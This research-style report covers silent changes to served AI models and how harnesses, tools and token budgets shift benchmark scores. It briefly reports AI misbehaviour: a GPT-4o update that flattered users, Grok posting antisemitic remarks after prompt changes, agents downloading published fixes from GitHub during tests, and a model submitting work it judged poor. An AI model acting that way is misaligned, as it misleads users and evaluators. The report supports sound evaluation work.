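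The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o referred to the old model, the new model and the new model with a different system prompt. A maths or coding result from early April may well have stayed accurate throughout, but a finding that GPT-4o rarely flattered its users would have been false for several days. An evaluator who relied on the name would have had no reason to suspect this.

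Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes overlapping faults in the company's serving software between early August and mid-September. The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. It initially affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

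Suppose the January firm had been testing Sonnet 4 at the time, with one request per task, and would normally have scored 72%. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the score would have dropped by only about 0.6 points at the initial misrouting rate, but in the worst hour it could have dropped by 11.5 points. Misrouted requests also clustered by user, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, that user's follow-ups tended to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests also varied by host, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's cloud.

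Another fault, on servers that used Google's chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The last fault came from a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable next tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Batching usually causes only small, harmless variation, but this bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its symptoms also changed depending on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

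Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting in 2025, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms that the later problems with Claude Code, in the spring of 2026, did not affect the API or the serving software. A developer who called the API directly would therefore have avoided the 2026 problems, but would have been exposed to the 2025 ones even with a pinned snapshot.

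The third case involved the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies to posts on the social network X, where Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified prompt reached users. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. On 14 May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change that had bypassed its review process.

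The July incident began when a change to other code that Grok depended on accidentally restored a set of outdated instructions, according to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours, and Grok posted antisemitic remarks during that time. The television station KEYT reported that one of the instructions was to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct.

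xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, which ought to let outsiders follow such changes. But the programmer Simon Willison found that the instruction about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the published history. That would fit xAI's explanation, since the text came in through code elsewhere, but it means that the public record was incomplete on the day when it mattered most. Within about a week xAI had changed the prompt yet again. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the new version was meant to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions before answering open-ended questions.

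### Whether outsiders can match a model to its evaluation

All three companies eventually explained what had happened. Without such an explanation, a reader of an evaluation needs another way to confirm that the model on offer is the one that was tested. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of how far this is possible for nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI, which serve models from several developers.

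The scorecard has 29 questions for all companies and four more for hosts. They include whether a developer can pin a version, whether the provider publishes a record of changes and whether safety evaluations identify the version tested. One person scored each company using public documents and ordinary API access, linking every score to a source and collecting more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores. The table gives the main results for the nine providers.

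| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that developers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| The pinned snapshot used in the safety evaluation | 1 of 9, and only partly |
| A way to match the model being served to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

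Anthropic is the exception in the fifth row. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which developers can call by name. However, some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest scores is sensible for a claim about the worst the model could do, but those scores don't describe the model that customers use.

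A report can describe extensive testing without identifying the exact version of the model tested. OpenAI's forty-page report on GPT-5 gives results for systems called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't specify which one produced the results, so someone who wanted to repeat the tests wouldn't know which to call.

Chatbot models are even harder to trace. None of the seven providers with both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot runs, so API test results may not apply to the chatbot, which can also have a different system prompt and filters.

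A provider meets the standard in the bottom row of the table only if outsiders can verify that the model answering their requests is the one that was evaluated. A dated model name in the API's reply isn't enough, because the provider supplies that name itself, and it doesn't cover the system prompt or the filters. A company could therefore serve exactly what it tested and still fail. Abraham and Bucknall state that they measured disclosure and that a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

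The companies' total scores deserve less weight than the individual findings. The average was 16.4 out of 37 points, but the ranking depends on whether one compares points or percentages. OpenAI has the most points, with 23, while Cohere has a slightly higher percentage because the two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it. The co-author checked the evidence but didn't score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. The scores of zero are more reliable because the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting them.

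They also found evidence that providers could do better. The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a string of characters computed from the files. If anyone changes the files, the hash changes too. An evaluator can write down the hash in January and call the same version in July, as long as Replicate keeps it available. This is a much stronger guarantee than a name, although the evaluator still has to trust that Replicate runs the files the hash refers to, and the hash doesn't fix the chips or the batch size.

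Hosts can also disclose numerical precision, as Together AI does for each model. For example, it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format. The other six hosts don't publish this information. One of them, Groq, serves the same model, so a buyer comparing the two can't tell whether both companies run it at the same precision.

An outsider could instead test the model again, but contracts may prohibit this. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking, and five other providers restrict the use of their services for competing products in language that could plausibly cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall suggest legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest, and a set of events that would trigger disclosure and new tests.

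### Detecting a change from the answers

Users' complaints helped reveal Anthropic's faults, but people also complain about models that haven't changed. Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng analysed more than 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. As Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports, they looked at pairs of models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of voters who judged both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The researchers think people had got used to better models. They assume the models were unchanged, which is hard for outsiders to confirm when a company hosts them.

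A few spot checks don't establish whether a model has changed either. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) found in *Test Before You Deploy* that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, and they suggested that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance could explain the result just as well.

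Separating real changes from chance requires a statistical test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed one in 2025 under the name model equality testing. Let P be the distribution of replies from one API and Q the distribution from another, or from the same API at a later date. The test asks whether P and Q are the same. It uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

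Here p and p′ are two replies from P, q and q′ are two replies from Q, E is the average over many such pairs, and k measures how similar two replies are, based on how many positions they differ at. If P and Q are the same, replies from different sources are as similar as replies from the same source, and the result is zero. With real samples it is never exactly zero, so the auditor checks whether it is larger than chance would explain.

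This method works with any API that returns text, but it needs a lot of text. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheaper method, logprob tracking, which uses the probabilities from which the model picks its next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities for the most likely tokens, usually the top 5 to 20. These values carry much more information than the chosen token alone. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 55%, the model will still usually choose it, so an observer who saw only the output would need many samples to notice the change.

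The auditor sends a one-letter prompt, asks for a single token in reply and records the log probabilities. After doing this several times before and after a suspected change, the auditor averages the values for each token and calculates

S = (1/n) Σ |mean logprob before − mean logprob after|

where n is the number of different tokens that appeared in any of the replies, and the sum runs over all of them. If a token is missing from one reply, the auditor fills in the lowest value in that reply, since the missing one can't be higher. Suppose three tokens appear, with averages of −0.50, −1.60 and −2.30 before and −0.55, −1.50 and −2.45 after. The differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so S is 0.10.

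Batching makes the values fluctuate, so S will be above zero even if nothing has changed. The auditor therefore runs a permutation test, repeatedly shuffling the replies from both periods together, splitting them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculating S. If nothing changed between the periods, the observed S should be similar to the values from these random splits. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the observed value. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles reach the observed value of 0.10, the p-value is 0.004, and ordinary fluctuation is an unlikely explanation.

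To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned some, removed a fraction of the weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They compared logprob tracking with two alternatives, model equality testing and a set of 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

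| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | Share of correct answers | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of 50-token replies | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

Logprob tracking and the algebra questions differ more clearly in cost than in overall accuracy, where their intervals overlap a good deal. Logprob tracking was clearly better at finding small changes. It could reliably detect the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the algebra questions required the removal of about 6% and model equality testing about half. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the model much less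 per step.

These results come from models with at most 8 billion weights, and none of the altered versions had a new system prompt or lower precision. Chauvin and colleagues expect most such changes to show up in the first token, but some would not. For instance, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by raising the stop probability only at later tokens.

### What the monitoring found

The low cost let Chauvin and colleagues monitor 189 API endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint here is one model as served by one provider. They followed some for only part of that time, so they collected 42.8 endpoint-years of data, or a little under three months per endpoint on average. They found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per endpoint per year, across 29 endpoints and seven providers.

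They counted a change only when S was above 1.0, which roughly means that a typical token became 2.7 times more or less likely, and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They could have missed many smaller changes. But two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so the 37 were not all separate events.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download those weights and keep them unchanged, but a customer who uses a hosting company depends on how that company serves the model. The high share also partly reflects the sample, since two hosts of open models, Chutes and Nebius, accounted for 107 of the 189 endpoints.

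No changes were detected on 19 OpenAI endpoints over 6.9 endpoint-years. That is reassuring for developers who call a fixed version through OpenAI's API. It is much less informative for ChatGPT users, because they got the April update to GPT-4o through a different product.

The method detects that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. In one case on Chutes, the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, and Chauvin and colleagues suspect a superficial change in how the software converted numbers into text. That might have no effect on a coding score, whereas a new snapshot could trigger the same alarm and lower the score by ten points. Measuring the effect requires running the coding test again, so the alarm is useful mainly as a signal of when to rerun it.

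The researchers had no way to confirm most of the changes. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also requires providers to return log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, did so.

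A system called Stability Monitor avoids that problem by looking only at the text of the answers. It sends a fixed set of questions, collects 800 answers, converts each into a list of numbers and compares the collection with an earlier one. ZDNet Korea's *AI에도 지문 있다…몰래 바뀐 모델 잡아내는 기술 등장* describes a trial in which the system caught four of five deliberate changes at the next check, including a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights and a move to different serving software. The fifth, a small reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect.

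In November 2025, the monitor's developers, from Project VAIL and the University of Illinois, also compared companies serving the same open model, Kimi K2. The service run by Moonshot, the model's creator, stayed stable throughout. At another host, DeepInfra, the monitor reported a change at almost every check. In December it flagged a change at a third host, Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had replaced hardware after a server failure. The answers differed measurably, even though the weights may not have changed.

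### Changed behaviour and lost capability

In the best-known study of change over time, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same prompts to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026) cites their findings that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1% and that the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

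As Chauvin and colleagues point out, the study compared versions that were openly different. It is therefore not evidence of silent updates, though people often cite it that way, and Chishti and colleagues are wrong to write that the fall in working code happened without any version change. A developer who had pinned the March version would have kept it until OpenAI retired it, while one who relied on an alias could have moved to the June version without changing any code.

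Soon after the study appeared, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that it had shown a change in behaviour, which many readers had mistaken for a loss of capability. The code results are the clearest example. The June version tended to put formatting marks around its code, and a computer can't run a file that contains them. A short script could have removed the marks, but the test counted those answers as failures without checking whether the code inside was correct.

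The result on prime numbers also supports their reading. In March, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 24.4 points, but in June the same request made almost no difference. This suggests that the June version responded differently to the prompt, and that a different prompt might have got better results. The study doesn't establish whether the June version still had the capability, since nobody can infer that from failures alone.

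The objection would not have helped a company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically, because its product would have stopped working in June even if the model could still program. The formatting change mattered for the claim that the model's output runs as delivered, but not for the claim that the model can write correct code. If an evaluator reports only the 52%, readers can't tell which claim it supports.

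Later work suggests that updates often make existing prompts less accurate. Panin cites a 2024 study by Wanqin Ma, Chenyang Yang and Christian Kästner, who found that 58.8% of the prompt-model combinations they tested lost accuracy after an API update. In 70.2% of those cases, the loss was more than five percentage points. Rewriting the prompts for the new version might have recovered some of that accuracy, but a test that keeps the old prompts can't measure how much.

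## How new harnesses, tools and computing budgets change measured capability

A model's measured capability can change a lot while its weights stay the same. In late November 2025, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents, published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, using HAL's own harness, CORE-Agent. In this benchmark, an agent receives the code and data from a scientific paper and has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, and it scored 78%. The HAL team spent three days checking the result and confirmed it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

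Carlini had also found that the scorer rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences and that some questions had more than one reasonable reading. After the team corrected these problems and dropped a task whose dataset had gone offline, the score rose from 78% to 95%. So, apart from chance, the harness accounts for the rise from 42% to 78%, and changes to the test account for the rest. Comparing 42% with 95% combines the two effects, because only the Claude Code run has a manually corrected score on HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

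### What the harness does between a model's steps

A language model only takes in and returns text, so to fix a bug it needs a harness that runs the model's commands, adds the output to the model's input and prompts it for the next step, sometimes more than a hundred times. The input grows with every step until it fills the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. A simple harness stops there, and the test usually records a failure.

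Compaction shortens the older part of the history so that the model can continue. The harness can keep only the latest messages, strip out less important tokens or have a model write a summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tests all three approaches, because a shortened history can lose a side constraint, such as an instruction not to touch a certain file.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into, and found that the model did better when the harness used compaction. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.5 without compaction would therefore understate what the model can do in a product that uses it.

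A model that runs out of context might have failed the task anyway. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. Qwen3.8-27B overflowed its context window in 11 of 45 attempts at the hardest tasks in mini-SWE-agent, the only one of the three harnesses without compaction. But it also failed most of those tasks in the other two, so more room for context alone would have helped it solve few of them.

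Retries help because small error rates add up over a long task. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finishing without a mistake. If the harness detects every failed step and lets the model retry it once, the success rate per step rises to 99.75% and the chance of finishing rises to 95%, even though the model's accuracy on each attempt is still 95%. Real retries will help less than this, because the model may repeat its mistake or the harness may not detect it.

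Many harnesses also keep a plan or to-do list for the model, which can backfire. In one of METR's (2026) runs of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the model worked through a four-step plan, recognised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

Some differences between harnesses are faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes two harnesses that gave the agent a different copy of the program Node from the one the grader used, and lost 13 attempts as a result. Liu and Han cite a much larger case, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

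### Search, code execution and other tools

A search engine gives a model information that its weights lack. A code interpreter does exact arithmetic and lets the model run a patch, read the error message and try again.

Once an agent has a few general tools, adding more may help little. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the command line in another. In each test, the number of the 45 hardest tasks that the model Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one, presumably because the remaining tools could do the same work. Extra tools can even lower performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the software company Vercel, whose agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after the company cut its tools from 15 to 2.

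Web search can also change what a test measures. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and in 71% of attempts with the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the official fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. If the vendor connects the coding assistant to web search in April, the assistant's July score on public bugs could rise because it can download published fixes, and the bank would see no such gain on its private code.

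### More tokens and more attempts

An agent can use a larger computing budget for one long attempt or for several separate ones. A long attempt gives it time to find and fix its mistakes, which works best where it can check its own work. Separate attempts let it start afresh, but then someone has to recognise which answer is right.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of budgets on cyber ranges. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance there by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. AISI's researchers then looked at budgets across several fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks and added earlier data from two cyber tests. They used compaction throughout and plotted success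 against tokens:

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the final score of attempt i, and κᵢ is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The term 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if κᵢ is within the budget t, and 0 otherwise. If three of four attempts succeed, after 2, 8 and 40 million tokens, the score is 25% at a budget of 5 million tokens, 50% at 10 million and 75% at 50 million. An evaluator can therefore use one set of long runs to calculate the score at every smaller budget.

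The table shows the average gain when McFadyen and colleagues went beyond the budgets that published evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
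| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain by about 10 points either way, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. Budgets may still matter for programming despite the small gain on SWE-Bench Pro, because the typical budget there was already large and the new one was not quite twice as large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference.

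The scoring rule in this experiment was generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and an attempt counted as a success if any of them was correct. In half the attempts, the model also learned after each submission whether its answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A programmer with good automated tests gets similar feedback, but someone asking for an expert opinion usually doesn't. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

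To judge whether a curve has flattened, they compare the score at the largest budget with the score at half of it:

g = [S(max) − S(max/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat any value below 1 as a plateau. If the coding assistant solves 70% of its tasks with 5 million tokens and 72% with 10 million, g is about 6.6. That is above the threshold, so 72% is its score for a budget of 10 million tokens, and it should score higher with a larger one.

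A model may stop improving with a larger token budget because it is stuck or because it has already completed most of the task. On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving, seemingly because it could not get further, while Claude Mythos Preview had stopped because it had already completed most of the steps. No model AISI tested finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

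A low token budget hides success on the longest tasks, which show how far a model can go, because agents run out of tokens on those tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work. AISI measures capability with a time horizon, the human working time of tasks on which a model has a given chance of success. For the leading models on its narrow cyber tasks, the 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Among models from the past year, the trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

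A single attempt at that larger budget is inexpensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of about $10 per run at 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only between 10 million and 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that the model couldn't do those tasks, when a determined customer could have solved them with the larger budget the same day.

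More tokens don't always help. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens on its software tasks, the result barely changed. Harnesses also use tokens at different rates, so changing the harness can have the same effect as changing the budget. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. Under a fixed token limit, the most expensive harness would have had to stop much earlier.

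### How large the gains are and when they come

An early attempt to compare such improvements expressed them in computing power. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain as

CEG = C′ / C

where C is the computing power that went into training the model, and C′ is what it would have taken to train a model that did equally well without the improvement. For example, a small model called Toolformer, which could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20.

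Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some matched an increase of more than twentyfold. Adapting a model to a technique typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, though running the model sometimes cost 100 times as much as before. They therefore suggested that developers leave a safety buffer and introduce protective measures before tests show that a model is dangerous.

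These figures are rough because they come from other researchers' experiments, many are lower bounds, and a gain on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Several of the techniques, including Toolformer, also changed the weights through fine-tuning. The measure doesn't show how long after a model's release an improvement arrives, but more recent tests do, at least for a few models. In the table, months run from the model's release to the publication of the new result.

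| Model | Change of harness | Result | Months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent to Claude Code | CORE-Bench: 42% to 78% | 1 or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CORE-Agent to Claude Code | CORE-Bench: 44% to 62% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent to Claude Code | CORE-Bench: 51% to 42% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | CORE-Agent to Claude Code | CORE-Bench: 33% to 47% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Automated improvement of a coding harness | Terminal-Bench 2: 69.7% to 77.0% | 2 or less |
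| Claude Opus 4.5 | METR's ReAct to Claude Code | METR's time horizon: no clear change | 3 |
| GPT-5 | METR's Triframe to Codex | METR's time horizon: no clear change | 6 |

The GPT-5.4 result comes from Zhang and colleagues' survey. The CORE-Bench results are single runs, and the percentages imply only 45 tasks. Opus 4.1's drop is only four tasks, so it could be chance. Opus 4.5's jump is sixteen tasks, which is far too many to be chance.

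The size of the gain has no obvious relation to the time since release. METR was already trying Claude Code in April 2025, before any of the models in the table came out. At least some of the gain on CORE-Bench was therefore probably available on the day each model was released, so the months in the table partly measure how long it took someone to test for it.

Updates to a mature harness seem to add much less. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one fixed model on 35 successive releases of the harness Qwen Code, using 50 programming tasks for each. They found no significant improvement in the tasks solved, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Fifty tasks are too few to judge any single release, but steady progress across 35 releases should have been visible. Liu and Han similarly found that Claude Opus 5's results differed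 by no more than one task between the current release of Claude Code and one from a year earlier. Both studies tested programming in harnesses that already worked well.

### Keeping a series comparable when the test changes

Evaluators improve their own tools too. METR estimates time horizons at a 50% chance of success. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of these estimates. For this version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, because the best models were succeeding at most of the shorter ones. METR also began running the tasks on Inspect, an open-source system from AISI, instead of its in-house software, Vivaria.

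METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models in the old series. The estimates didn't all move in the same direction, so METR couldn't simply convert the old numbers. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, which were very wide.

To find out how much of this was due to the software, METR ran some models under both systems on the old tasks and the new ones. The table gives the estimated horizons in minutes for the three models tested in all four combinations.

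| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, and METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts and harness suited them slightly better. On the new tasks, the software made almost no difference. METR concludes that the new tasks and random variation explain most of the shift, and the figures for o3 are consistent with that conclusion.

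The change also shortened the estimated doubling time of horizons for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Running those models in the new setup would have required major changes to the harness, and some other models were no longer available.

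Statistical methods also affect measured capability. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, and this alone lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes the series, keeps versions 1.0 and 1.1 separate, so readers can avoid comparing numbers across versions.

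### A standard harness or the best one available

A standard harness makes it easier to compare models, but OpenAI warns that it can understate a model's capability if the harness lacks a feature the model needs. The best harness available gives a closer estimate of what the model can do, but it makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

Researchers disagree about how strongly harnesses affect scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. In their main example, six leading models score within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro in one standard harness, while Opus 4.5 gains 9.5 points when it moves from that harness to Claude Code. They would accept comparisons that use a single disclosed harness or that run every model in every harness.

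Much of their evidence comes from public leaderboards, where nobody repeated the runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. More controlled experiments mostly found smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. When Liu and Han repeated runs with nothing changed, 13% of the hard tasks switched between success and failure. The share was also 13% when they changed the harness, and 26% when they changed the model. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models ranked in the same order on AI research tasks in all three harness settings, and the harness mainly affected how consistent their results were.

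Zhang and colleagues can reply that their claim covers only models of similar strength, and that the models in these experiments may not have been similar enough. They also expect a harness to help some models and hurt others, which Liu and Han did find. As in Gringras's safety tests, the average hides large effects in opposite directions. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks.

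CORE-Bench is the strongest case against the standard harness, because there the harness also failed to compare models reliably. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored 42%, below the older Opus 4.1 at 51%. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 78% and Opus 4.1 scored 42%. The HAL team had assumed that models and harnesses were largely independent. It now suspects that Anthropic tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions were holding back stronger models, and it is considering harnesses suited to particular models.

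METR's practice seems the best compromise. It keeps its standard harnesses for the series and occasionally checks them against the vendors' own products. In the February 2026 check, METR repeatedly resampled its results. Claude Code beat the standard harness in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, close to an even split, and Codex beat it in 14.5% for GPT-5. METR could therefore keep using the standard harness for both purposes, at least for those models and tasks. If such a check finds a gap like the one on CORE-Bench, the standard score no longer supports a claim about what the model can do, and the evaluator should publish both numbers.

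### When new tooling ends a result's validity

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists new tools, longer context windows and new agent frameworks among the reasons to test a model again. But evaluators can't retest a model for every harness release, because the five open-source harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues followed averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week.

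Running Opus 4.5 in the same product raised its score by 36 points over HAL's harness but made no measurable difference over METR's. HAL's harness had been holding the model back on the tasks tested, and METR's had not. This suggests that a finding that a model can't do something stops being valid when new tooling removes the bottleneck that caused the original failures. If the tooling improves something else, the finding can still hold.

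Applying this rule requires knowing why the model failed. METR's elicitation guidelines sort failures by how easy they are to fix. Spurious failures, such as those caused by a harness that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, have a simple fix that works everywhere. Real failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs fall in between, because a fix for one task may cause trouble in another. METR advises evaluators to repair spurious failures, or count them as successes, before reporting a score. The remaining failures are then less likely to disappear with the next harness. METR describes these categories as informed guesses that it hasn't confirmed by experiment.

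Later work gives them some support. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a system that rewrites its own harness around a fixed model and keeps the changes that help. Those changes addressed the main causes of failure in the original harness, such as missing output files or endless loops of tool calls, and they differed from model to model. Liu and Han traced most of OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B to a limit on the length of each response. OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue after a response reaches the limit, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

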